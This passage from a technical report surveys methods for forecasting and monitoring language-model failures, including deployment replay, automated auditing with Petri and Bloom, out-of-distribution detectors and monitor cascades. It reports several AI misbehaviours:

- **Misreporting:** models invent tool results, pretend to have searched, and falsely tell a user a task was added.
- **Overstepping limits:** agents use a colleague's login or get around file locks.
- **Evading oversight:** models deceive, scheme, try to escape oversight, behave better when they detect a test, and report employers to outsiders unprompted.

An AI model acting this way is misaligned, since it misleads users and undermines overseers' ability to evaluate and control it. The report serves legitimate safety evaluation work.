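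3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, and freeze a grader for each one, which is a prompt that makes another model label the answers. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real answers and compare.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. The sample excluded business customers, people who don't let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and conversations with attached files, so the misbehaviour rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

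The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most convincing part of the study, because the team settled them before looking at the real results. The team revised them after the release, once it had made the simulation more realistic. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
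| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Unsafe answers about self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered three releases and only the categories of disallowed content, such as hate and extremism. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times (92%) and the usual test 7 times (54%).

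Three of the usual test's six misses were ties. Its extremism prompts drew no bad answers from any of the models, so it couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the usual test gets 7 out of 10 right, compared with 9 out of 10 for the other method, which is a much less impressive gap. But the usual test still failed to detect a real increase in extremist content, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

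The simulation did not beat a forecast that takes much less work, which assumes that each rate will stay where it was for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This advantage is of limited use because nobody knows before release which categories those will be, but a developer can still treat a forecast of a large change as a reason to investigate.

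GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, a behaviour known as calculator hacking. As far as OpenAI knows, this was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour in the traffic it studied. The team later found it by auditing simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, and could probably have found it the same way before release. That is encouraging, but it is one fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

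For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and the real software, and much less from changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They have since fixed the difference they most suspect, but only forecasts for later models can show whether that was enough.

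### What a replay can miss

OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, and the audit must then detect it. The claim that GPT-5.4 introduced no new misbehaviour covers only kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 answers, and it assumes that the audit finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample.

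The method replays only one answer per conversation, and the earlier answers come from the old model. If the new model tends to agree a little more with a suspicious user at every turn, the replay will show one slightly too agreeable answer but not the conversation that 50 such answers would have produced. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. That result concerns the overall estimates, though, and may not hold for the rare conversations that go badly wrong over hundreds of messages. Old traffic also can't contain questions that people will ask only after a new feature appears.

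Replaying the work of a software agent is harder, because its commands can have real effects, such as deleting a database. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the result of each command. In a trial based on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, it gave that model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a store of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, compared with 50% for random guessing.

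Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that forecasting research has also used as a source of toxic prompts. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44 across three GPT-5 models, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

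Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks. Errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to check a model's behaviour in ordinary chat, but should not rely on it for agents.

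### Having one model test another

In automated auditing, one model creates difficult situations for another, so testers don't have to wait for them to turn up in traffic. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the best-known tool. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a scenario. An "auditor" model plays the user and invents the results of any tool calls, while the "target" model responds as it would to a customer. If an approach isn't working, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. A "judge" model then scores each transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the worst scores.

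One of Petri's standard instructions has the auditor play a hospital patient who believes their doctor is poisoning them through a drip. A random sample of a few thousand chats would probably contain no conversation like this, but a researcher can use Petri to produce one as often as they want.

Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models and found deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Models working as agents inside fictional companies sometimes tried to report their employer to outsiders, even when the "wrongdoing" was pouring clean water into the ocean. A developer who tested only whether models ignore real crimes would have missed this behavior.

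Petri is meant for exploring, while its companion tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures one behaviour at a time. In Bloom, a model studies a description of the behaviour, writes many scenarios that might bring it out, plays them through with the target, and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The "elicitation rate" is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways, and compared each with the same model without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten oddities. The exception was self-promotion, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

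Bloom's elicitation rate depends on the scenarios and on which model plays the user, so it does not estimate how often users will see a behaviour. For one of the ten oddities, a growing peppiness over the conversation, the altered model scored about 6 points above the ordinary one when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but about 1 point above it when GPT-5 did. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also describes the absolute level of Petri's scores as largely arbitrary, since it depends on how many of the scenarios could bring out a given behaviour. Both tools are better suited to comparing models under identical conditions.

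Even those comparisons depend on the judge. When one model scored the same Petri transcript twice, the two sets of scores correlated at between 0.75 and 0.85. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models lower scores for misbehaviour than other judges did, which may be favouritism. In the Bloom study, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, correlated at 0.86 with human scores, but on only 40 transcripts, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Claude's mistakes. Reading the transcripts with the worst scores will expose a judge's false alarms, but finding the failures it missed also requires reading transcripts it scored as harmless.

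Sheahan and Carroll ranked models by how often a judge saw any misbehaviour in their answers to WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, this ranking agreed with Petri's on 53 of 55 pairs of models. The agreement is surprising because most of WildChat is ordinary chat, while Petri's scenarios are extreme. One possibility is that a model that behaves well in ordinary conversations also behaves well in extreme ones. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults, such as inventing facts and giving in too easily, may largely determine Petri's overall score. If so, a developer who wants to know about rare, severe failures should look at the individual transcripts instead of the overall score.

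### When the model recognises the test

Audits can also mislead because a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

Invented scenarios contain many clues that they are tests. Anthropic noticed messages dated 2024 in tests of models that had learned about later events. Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats, and asked nearly six times as many questions per message.

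For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. These changes led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed signs of recognising the test. But the new scenarios hid the opportunity to misbehave among routine material, and some models apparently never noticed it, which gave them the same good score as models that noticed it and didn't misbehave.

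*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a judge one audit and one real coding session and asking which was real. The judge picked the audit 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% of the time when the auditor could use real instructions, tools and code. The target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated on its coding tasks about as often in the more realistic audits, so clues that it was being audited may not have affected its behaviour much in this case.

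Using real materials didn't make the audit more convincing when the scenario itself was hard to believe. In a scenario where the model learned that it was about to be shut down, the judge almost never mistook the audit for the real session, even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19%.

Rare inputs are especially hard to test realistically, because even real conversations can look like tests if they are strange enough. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the ones with harmful requests to be the least realistic. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can make a model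 mention that it might be in a test. Even after a tester removes mistakes such as a wrong date, an extraordinary emergency will still look unusual. A model might also treat a real emergency as a test.

Starting from real sessions avoids part of the problem. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 coding sessions from a public collection, cut each at a natural break, and had an auditor continue from there towards a chosen situation. In one situation, the agent has to submit some code, its own login fails, and a colleague's working login is in a nearby file. Each session was used with three situations and three models, for a total of 900 audits.

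In a check on ten of the sessions, a judge picked the continued version over an unrelated real session 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch. None of the models said outright that it was being tested, although models showed some suspicion in five of the 900 transcripts.

The agents used the colleague's login in between 1% and 6% of sessions, depending on the model. In another situation, where a file was locked against changes, all three models sometimes got around the lock. When Lim and Neo added a written rule against this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did it. These are failure rates within a situation, fₖ in the formula for total harm. To forecast how often an agent will use someone else's login, a company would also need pₖ, the share of sessions in which the agent's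 own login fails and another is available.

Anthropic has handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. A Petri add-on called Dish now lets testers audit an agent inside the same software it runs in for customers, which, according to Meridian Labs, leaves fewer invented details for the agent to notice. *ANCHOR* (2026) focuses on deliberate misuse. It starts from real cases of harm and has the auditor play a malicious user, a role that ordinary auditor models often refuse or play badly.

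### Finding groups that fail together

Developers who already have a large set of test results can look for groups of inputs that fail unusually often. A subset of inputs with a common feature is called a slice, and the search for slices that nobody has labelled is called slice discovery. It usually has four steps:

1. Use a model to turn every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar examples.
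2. Cluster the examples so that each cluster contains similar inputs with similar errors.
3. Describe what the examples in a bad cluster have in common.
4. Collect new examples that fit the description, and check whether the system fails on those too.

People often skip the last step, checking a suspicious cluster against new examples, although chance alone will produce some clusters with high error rates. Suppose a system is wrong on 5% of all inputs and has no weak spots, and an engineer divides 10,000 test results into 200 clusters of 50. About two of the clusters will contain at least seven errors, an error rate of 14% or more. A method that uses the errors to form clusters will produce even more false leads. If the engineer then collects 200 new examples of a suspicious kind and finds 10 errors (5%), the high error rate in the cluster was probably due to chance. About 28 errors (14%)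 would confirm a weak spot.

Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, automated the first three steps for images and other data. It embeds images and text in the same space, so it can describe a cluster with the closest phrase. In 1,235 trials where the researchers knew which slice of the data was failing, Domino found the slice in 36%, 12 percentage points better than earlier methods. It produced the slice's exact name in 35% of trials. Because Domino missed most of the known failing slices, a developer should not treat an empty result as evidence that there are none.

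A language model can now draft the description in the third step from a list of failed examples, which makes the method easier to apply to chatbots. But a fluent description can make a meaningless cluster sound convincing, so the check on new examples matters more.

Slice discovery needs data that already includes the failing group and has the errors marked. It can separate X-rays with chest drains from those without, but it can't find a disease that none of the patients in the dataset had. A test set may contain only two or three examples of a very rare class, too few to form a cluster.

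### Searching for the likeliest crash

Engineers with a simulator can search for failures that no dataset contains. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to examine ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about possible mid-air collisions, and researchers later applied it to automated cars. The method looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure.

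In a driving simulator, a search algorithm controls the things that the car can't, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the sensor readings. At each moment t it chooses a disturbance xₜ, and the simulator works out what the car does next. The algorithm tries to maximise

Σ log p(xₜ) − D

where p(xₜ) is the probability of each disturbance and D is zero if the run ends in a crash. If it doesn't, D is a large penalty that grows with how far the car was from crashing. The penalty guides the search towards near misses and then towards crashes. Among the crashes, the first term favours those that need the least unlikely events.

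For example, suppose one crash requires a single sensor error with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another requires three events in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The first crash has a log-probability of about −9.2 and the second, at 1 in 1,000, about −6.9, so the search should prefer the second. An engineer who looked only for extreme disturbances could easily overlook it, because each of its events is unremarkable.

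The result is the most likely path to failure, not the total probability of failure. If that path has a probability of 1 in a million and 10,000 other paths each have a probability of 1 in 100 million, the other paths together are 100 times as likely. Engineers can estimate the total with importance sampling once they know roughly where the failures are.

The search also depends on what the simulator allows. If the simulated pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, the search can't reveal that a car mishandles jaywalkers, whom Uber's engineers had left out of their design. The probabilities can also be wrong, and an error changes which crash looks most likely. Getting them right is probably the main obstacle to using the method on chatbots, because engineers have reasonable models of sensor noise but nobody has a reliable probability for what a frightened person will type next.

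### What people add

Automated searches still depend on people for their starting points. Anthropic found that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying one that a person has described. Newer models may be better at inventing scenarios, but they would still need a source of information about situations that people seldom write down.

Domain experts can recognise a failure that a general tester would mistake for a good answer. A radiologist noticed that an X-ray model was missing collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains, and expert testers sensed that something was off about the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release. The GPT-4o case also shows that experts' doubts are easy to overrule when every metric looks good. It would help to ask the experts for specific conversations that worried them and turn those into a test.

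People affected by a system know about situations that neither developers nor experts see. After Waymo updated its software, the Austin school district kept documenting Waymo cars that passed its buses. But someone has to ask the people who are least likely to complain. Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated those conversations favourably, and a person who is wrongly told that they don't qualify for help may leave without complaining.

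Past incidents and complaints are a good source of test cases because they are hard to dismiss as far-fetched. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combines scenarios from Petri and Bloom with others that researchers wrote by hand, partly from documented incidents. People reviewed all the machine-written scenarios for realism before use. A developer can get more out of each incident by changing one detail at a time. If an airline's chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong refund policy, the team could change the airline's rule, the date of travel or the relative who died, and see which changes make the error disappear. A test set built only from past incidents will still miss failures that nobody has noticed yet.

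### Choosing methods for a benefits-advice chatbot

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that answers 500,000 questions a year about housing, disability and unemployment benefits, and wants to replace the model behind it. The worst likely failure is a confident wrong answer that leads someone not to apply, or to miss an appeal deadline, and then to lose their home. The figures in this example are invented.

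The city should start by using benefits advisers, claimants and past appeal decisions to list situations in which a wrong answer would be serious. One adviser might mention people whose payments change during a long stay in hospital. A search of old conversations shows that 1 in 2,000 concerns this, or 250 a year. A random replay of 20,000 conversations would contain only about ten such cases, too few to measure the error rate reliably.

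So the team writes 300 varied questions about hospital stays, and the advisers supply the correct answers. If the new model gets all 300 right, the failure rate is probably no higher than 1%, or at most two or three wrong answers a year. If it gets 30 wrong, about 25 people a year would get a wrong answer, and the team should fix the problem or have the chatbot pass these questions to an adviser. Both figures assume that the test questions resemble what claimants type, which is often shorter and vaguer than what an adviser would write.

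Replaying the 20,000 recent conversations can still reveal common errors that nobody put on the list. The advisers can't read every answer, so a judge model flags the suspicious ones. Suppose it flags 400, and the advisers also read 500 of the other 19,600. If they find five mistakes among those 500, the judge has missed about 200 overall, and its error count is far too low. The team also has to check whether any rules have changed since the conversations. Otherwise the judge may mark a correct new answer as wrong or accept an outdated one.

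An automated auditor would be most useful for conversations where the important fact comes up in passing. It could play someone who mentions an eviction notice in the second message and later asks only how to fill in a form, varying how clearly the person writes and how long after mentioning the notice they ask. Advisers would read the lowest-scoring transcripts and a sample of the rest. The scores shouldn't be reported as failure rates, because the auditor chose the situations.

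Slice discovery can wait until the team has a few hundred confirmed errors. It might then reveal a possible weakness, such as questions from self-employed carers, which the team would check with new questions. Adaptive stress testing is a poor fit because there is no good simulator of claimants. But if the city has an official calculator for benefit amounts, a simple program could generate thousands of households, run each one through both the chatbot and the calculator, and list every disagreement. This would cover unusual combinations of age, income and disability with much less work than writing conversations by hand, but it would miss any mistake the calculator shares.

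## Detecting unusual inputs and failures in live use

After releasing its benefits chatbot, the city has to find failures among answers that nobody has checked. A monitor, software that examines live traffic and raises alarms, can look for an unusual input, an uncertain model or a harmful outcome. Each of these can occur without the other two, as the invented examples in the table show.

| What happens | Unusual input | Uncertain model | Harmful outcome |
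|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant asks about rent support in rhyming couplets. The chatbot gives the same correct answer every time. | Yes | No | No |
| A claimant asks how long a decision takes. Repeated answers range from three weeks to six, but she has nothing to decide and waits just as long whichever one she reads. | No | Yes | No |
| A claimant asks for the appeal deadline. The rule changed last month, the chatbot gives the old deadline every time, and he appeals too late. | No | No | Yes |

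The city cares most about harm, but a harm such as a missed deadline happens weeks later and outside the chat. Most monitors therefore measure something available immediately, such as how unusual the message looks, and they are useful only to the extent that that measurement correlates with harm.

### Scoring how unusual an input is

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the model's confidence. For a classifier, this is the probability of its most likely class, and the detector treats a low value as a sign that the input is unusual. For a language model, the detector can measure how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

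Distance-based detectors use the embedding f(x), the list of numbers that a model computes for input x. They record the average μ and the covariance Σ (how the numbers vary, separately and together) for a set of reference inputs, and then calculate the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)]

The distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the reference inputs vary little. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An input that differs from the average by 5 in only the first number has a distance of 0.5, while one that differs by 5 in only the second has a distance of 5. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter, measures an input's distance from the filter's safe and unsafe training examples, and flags the input if it is far from both.

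Density-based detectors ask how probable the text itself is. The usual measure is perplexity:

exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)]

where u₁ to u_N are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Outsiders can seldom search a model's training data, and perplexity is a reasonable substitute. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that, for one model with public training data, a statement's perplexity was closely related to how often its word sequences appeared in that data.

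Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that confidence and distance are the wrong things to measure. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes an airplane from both, so it may label an airplane a dog with high confidence. The researchers trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.537, meaning it rated a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only slightly more than half the time. The classifier's embeddings of dogs and cats largely overlapped.

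Choosing better features for the distance helps only if one knows which kind of unusual input to look for. When Li and colleagues kept the features that best exposed one set of unusual images, they detected those images better but other kinds worse.

Language models have similar problems. In *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), a confidence score separated law questions from a reference science quiz with an AUC of 0.78, but questions from a similar science quiz with an AUC of only 0.61. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested several scores on a small language model trained on a broad collection of text. Perplexity and distance both separated tweets from the reference texts almost perfectly. For posts from the forum 4chan, perplexity had an AUC of 0.65 and distance had an AUC of 0.35, which is below 0.5 and means that distance usually rated a 4chan post as more normal than a reference text.

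### Familiar words with a new meaning

A detector can rate unusual inputs as more normal than ordinary ones, even when the two groups have different centres. Suppose a detector scores tweets by their distance from a reference point, and ordinary tweets are centred on that point with an average squared distance of 9. Ironic tweets are centred 1 unit away, with an average squared distance of 4 from their own centre. Their average squared distance from the reference point is 1² + 4 = 5, so most of them will probably look more normal than ordinary tweets.

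Saghir (2026) found this pattern in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*. The detector summarised how a small language model's internal numbers changed from layer to layer, then measured how far each tweet's summary was from those of non-ironic tweets. Its AUC for irony was 0.435, which means it tended to rank ironic tweets as less unusual than non-ironic ones. The features did contain information about irony, because a simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.614 with them. The result was similar for toxic comments, but the same detector did well on spam and on one set of jailbreaks.

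Text length can also make a detector look better than it is. Another detector in Saghir's tests had mostly detected length, since its AUC for spam fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when the spam and normal messages were of similar length.

The changed appeal deadline is even harder to detect because it is concept drift, which no detector that looks only at inputs can find. The city would do better to keep a list of rule changes and rerun the relevant test questions after each one.

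### Adding a detector to a safety filter

Many chatbots already have a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Commercial guard models are hard to test on new kinds of failure, because their training data may well include the failures used in the test. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. They set every monitor to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

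The table shows the share of each kind of failure that the monitors caught. The monitors were based on Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model.

| Failure missing from the training data | Guard model alone | With perplexity and distance added |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
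| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The guard model caught 91% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it was trained on, but it lost about two-thirds of that ability on new kinds. The detectors recovered only a small part of this loss, but they were still a better use of computing power than a larger guard model. In another model family, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times its size.

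The failures involving tools look almost completely normal. In one example, the assistant tries to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list and the tool returns an error, but the assistant tells the user it added the task. Perplexity is based on the average surprise (−log P) per token over the whole conversation, which hides a short anomaly. If 290 tokens have a surprise of 2 and ten have a surprise of 6, the average rises only to 2.13.

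More varied training data did not reliably solve the problem either. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the seven missing kinds and tested it on the one left out. The training helped a lot when that kind was hidden tool use or scheming, but made little difference for most of the others.

The detectors also flagged harmless conversations just because they were unfamiliar. The guard model alone flagged none of a set of safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, but with the distance score added it flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut this to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as many real failures. However, somebody has to notice the problem before they can fix it this way, and 7.6% is still far above the 1% for ordinary conversations.

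A different design may transfer better between languages. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful ones. They report that its results varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. The detector uses embeddings from models built to represent a text's meaning, and these may place a Swahili question close to its English translation. They also report that it cut unnecessary refusals by 75% on a benchmark designed to measure them.

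However, the safe prompts in most of these tests came from chatbot instruction datasets, while the harmful texts came from other datasets, including tweets. A detector could score well by telling these kinds of text apart, without recognising harm. Saghir's result for spam shows how large such an effect can be.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

A monitor can ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. The best-known measure of disagreement is semantic entropy, which takes three steps:

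1. Draw several answers at random from the model.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, according to a model trained to judge this.
3. Calculate H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, where p_c is the share of answers in group c.

With five answers, H is 0 if they all agree and 2.32 bits if they all differ. If three answers give an appeal deadline of one month, one gives six weeks and one gives two months, H is 1.37 bits. Grouping matters because a model's uncertainty can be low for each word and still be high for the overall answer, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out.

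Semantic entropy can work well when a model's mistakes vary. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used a version of it to find a small model's mistakes on school maths problems, with an AUC of 0.871. They also got a strong result on invented arithmetic questions, but it meant very little, because counting the digits and operations in each question predicted the mistakes just as well without asking a model anything. Tests of an uncertainty measure should therefore compare it with a simple estimate of how hard each question looks.

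Semantic entropy is much worse at detecting errors when a model repeats the same mistake. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers were slightly less consistent than right ones, but the difference was too small to be useful. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all of a model's answers to a question agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. Vision-language models that count two kidneys in nearly every patient with one fused kidney would look very reliable if judged by semantic entropy.

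Asking a second model can expose some of these mistakes. *CoE* (2026) points out that two models can each be confident in a different answer, which repeatedly asking only one of them would not reveal. Agreement between models is weaker evidence because they can make the same mistakes, as the seven systems tested on difficult medical cases did.

To catch rare outputs, the monitor has to include the answer the user received in its comparison. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a painkiller in 1 answer out of 10,000, and a user gets that answer. Five fresh answers to the same question will almost certainly agree with each other, so their entropy is zero, but they will all contradict the one the user got. Comparing the delivered answer with the fresh ones should catch this, but it requires generating five extra answers for every one served.

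### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. Let π be the share of messages that are real events, r the share of events that the monitor catches, and f the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. The precision of the monitor, which is the share of its alarms that are real, is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 1,000,000 messages contain 100 real events, and the monitor catches 90% of them.

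| Share of other messages wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching all 100 events at a 1% false alarm rate would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms raises precision far more, but it usually requires a stricter threshold, which misses more events. A developer therefore needs to know how many events the monitor catches at a very low false alarm rate.

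The AUC doesn't provide this, because it averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would produce far too many alarms. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written text on subjects missing from their training data. On those subjects, the share of machine-written texts caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell much more than the AUC did. The monitor in the table needs a false alarm rate of 0.01%, 100 times lower, for about half of its alarms to be real.

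Live traffic can also produce many more false alarms than a test does. If 2% of the million messages were in unfamiliar languages, and the monitor wrongly flagged them as often as Feng and colleagues' distance detector wrongly flagged Swahili, those messages alone would add nearly 20,000 false alarms.

### Cheap checks followed by expensive ones

An alarm with a precision of 0.9% is still informative, since a flagged message is about 90 times as likely as a random message to be a real event. A cascade uses this by running a check that needs few resources on every message, and a check that needs more only on the messages the first one flags.

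Suppose a larger model checks the 10,089 flagged messages from the example. It confirms 90% of the real events and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. That leaves 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 45%. If the expensive check costs 50 times as much as the cheap one, the cascade costs about 3% as much as running the expensive check on every message. But the cascade misses 19 events, while the cheap check alone missed ten.

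This calculation is probably too optimistic, because messages that the first check misclassified are likely to be harder for the second one too. If the larger model wrongly confirmed 10% of the false alarms, the precision would be only 7.5%. The second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence. For example, a program that compares the assistant's statements with the tool's record would expose the lie about the to-do list.

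Companies also use cascades to answer questions, with a small model handling most of them and passing the rest to a larger model. Pishehvar and colleagues stress that evidence that the small model is wrong doesn't show that the larger one would be right. Both models get easy questions right and the hardest ones wrong, so passing a question on helps mainly when it is of medium difficulty. In a test on obscure facts, neither model had the necessary knowledge, and looking the facts up would probably have helped more than using a larger model.

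The cost of measuring uncertainty can cancel out the savings. If the small model has to answer each question k times, and the system passes on a share s of questions to a model that costs γ times as much per answer, the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model only if

γ > k / (1 − s)

If the small model generates ten answers per question and passes on 10% of questions, the cascade saves money only if the large model costs more than 11 times as much as the small one. In one pair from the study, the large model was about 12 times the size of the small one, and the cascade would have lost money if it had passed on 30% of questions.

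### Estimating what the monitor missed

You can't tell from a monitor's alarms how many events it missed, so somebody has to examine messages it didn't flag. In the first example, ten events are hidden among about 990,000 unflagged messages. A random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any of them. If reviewers find nothing in that sample, there could still be up to 297 missed events by the rule of three, and the monitor could be catching as few as 23% of events.

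Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of work by concentrating on messages that almost triggered an alarm. Suppose they take the 20,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores, read a random quarter of them and find two events. Each event found represents four in the whole group, so the estimate for the group is eight. Importance sampling uses the same kind of correction.

This approach won't find events that the monitor scored as normal, such as the old appeal deadline. The city should therefore keep a smaller random sample of everything else, and the people who read it need to know the current rules. The city can also add test conversations with known failures to the traffic that the monitor checks. A drop in the share that the monitor catches is a useful warning, but only for kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

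### Finding patterns without reading conversations

A monitor needs a description of what to look for, or at least a reference set of normal inputs. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations that nobody had defined in advance, without employees reading the chats. It works in five steps:

1. A model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
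2. Software turns the topics into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each cluster, based on a sample of the conversations in it.
4. Related clusters are combined into broader categories, so that an analyst can move from "writing" to a particular kind of writing.
5. The analyst explores the clusters on a map, coloured by features such as the share of requests that the chatbot refused.

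Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a company could afford to do it often.

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam meant to rank highly in search engines. Each request may have looked harmless on its own, but the pattern across accounts revealed the network. Analysts also used Clio to watch for unexpected problems when new features came out, and to find topics on which the existing safety classifiers flagged too much or too little.

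Clio is poorly suited to finding single events. To protect privacy, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would produce about ten cases in a run of a million, and Clio would drop them. The clustering step might also put those ten into a larger group on a similar topic, whose summary wouldn't mention them. Lowering the minimum would reveal smaller patterns but weaken privacy protection.

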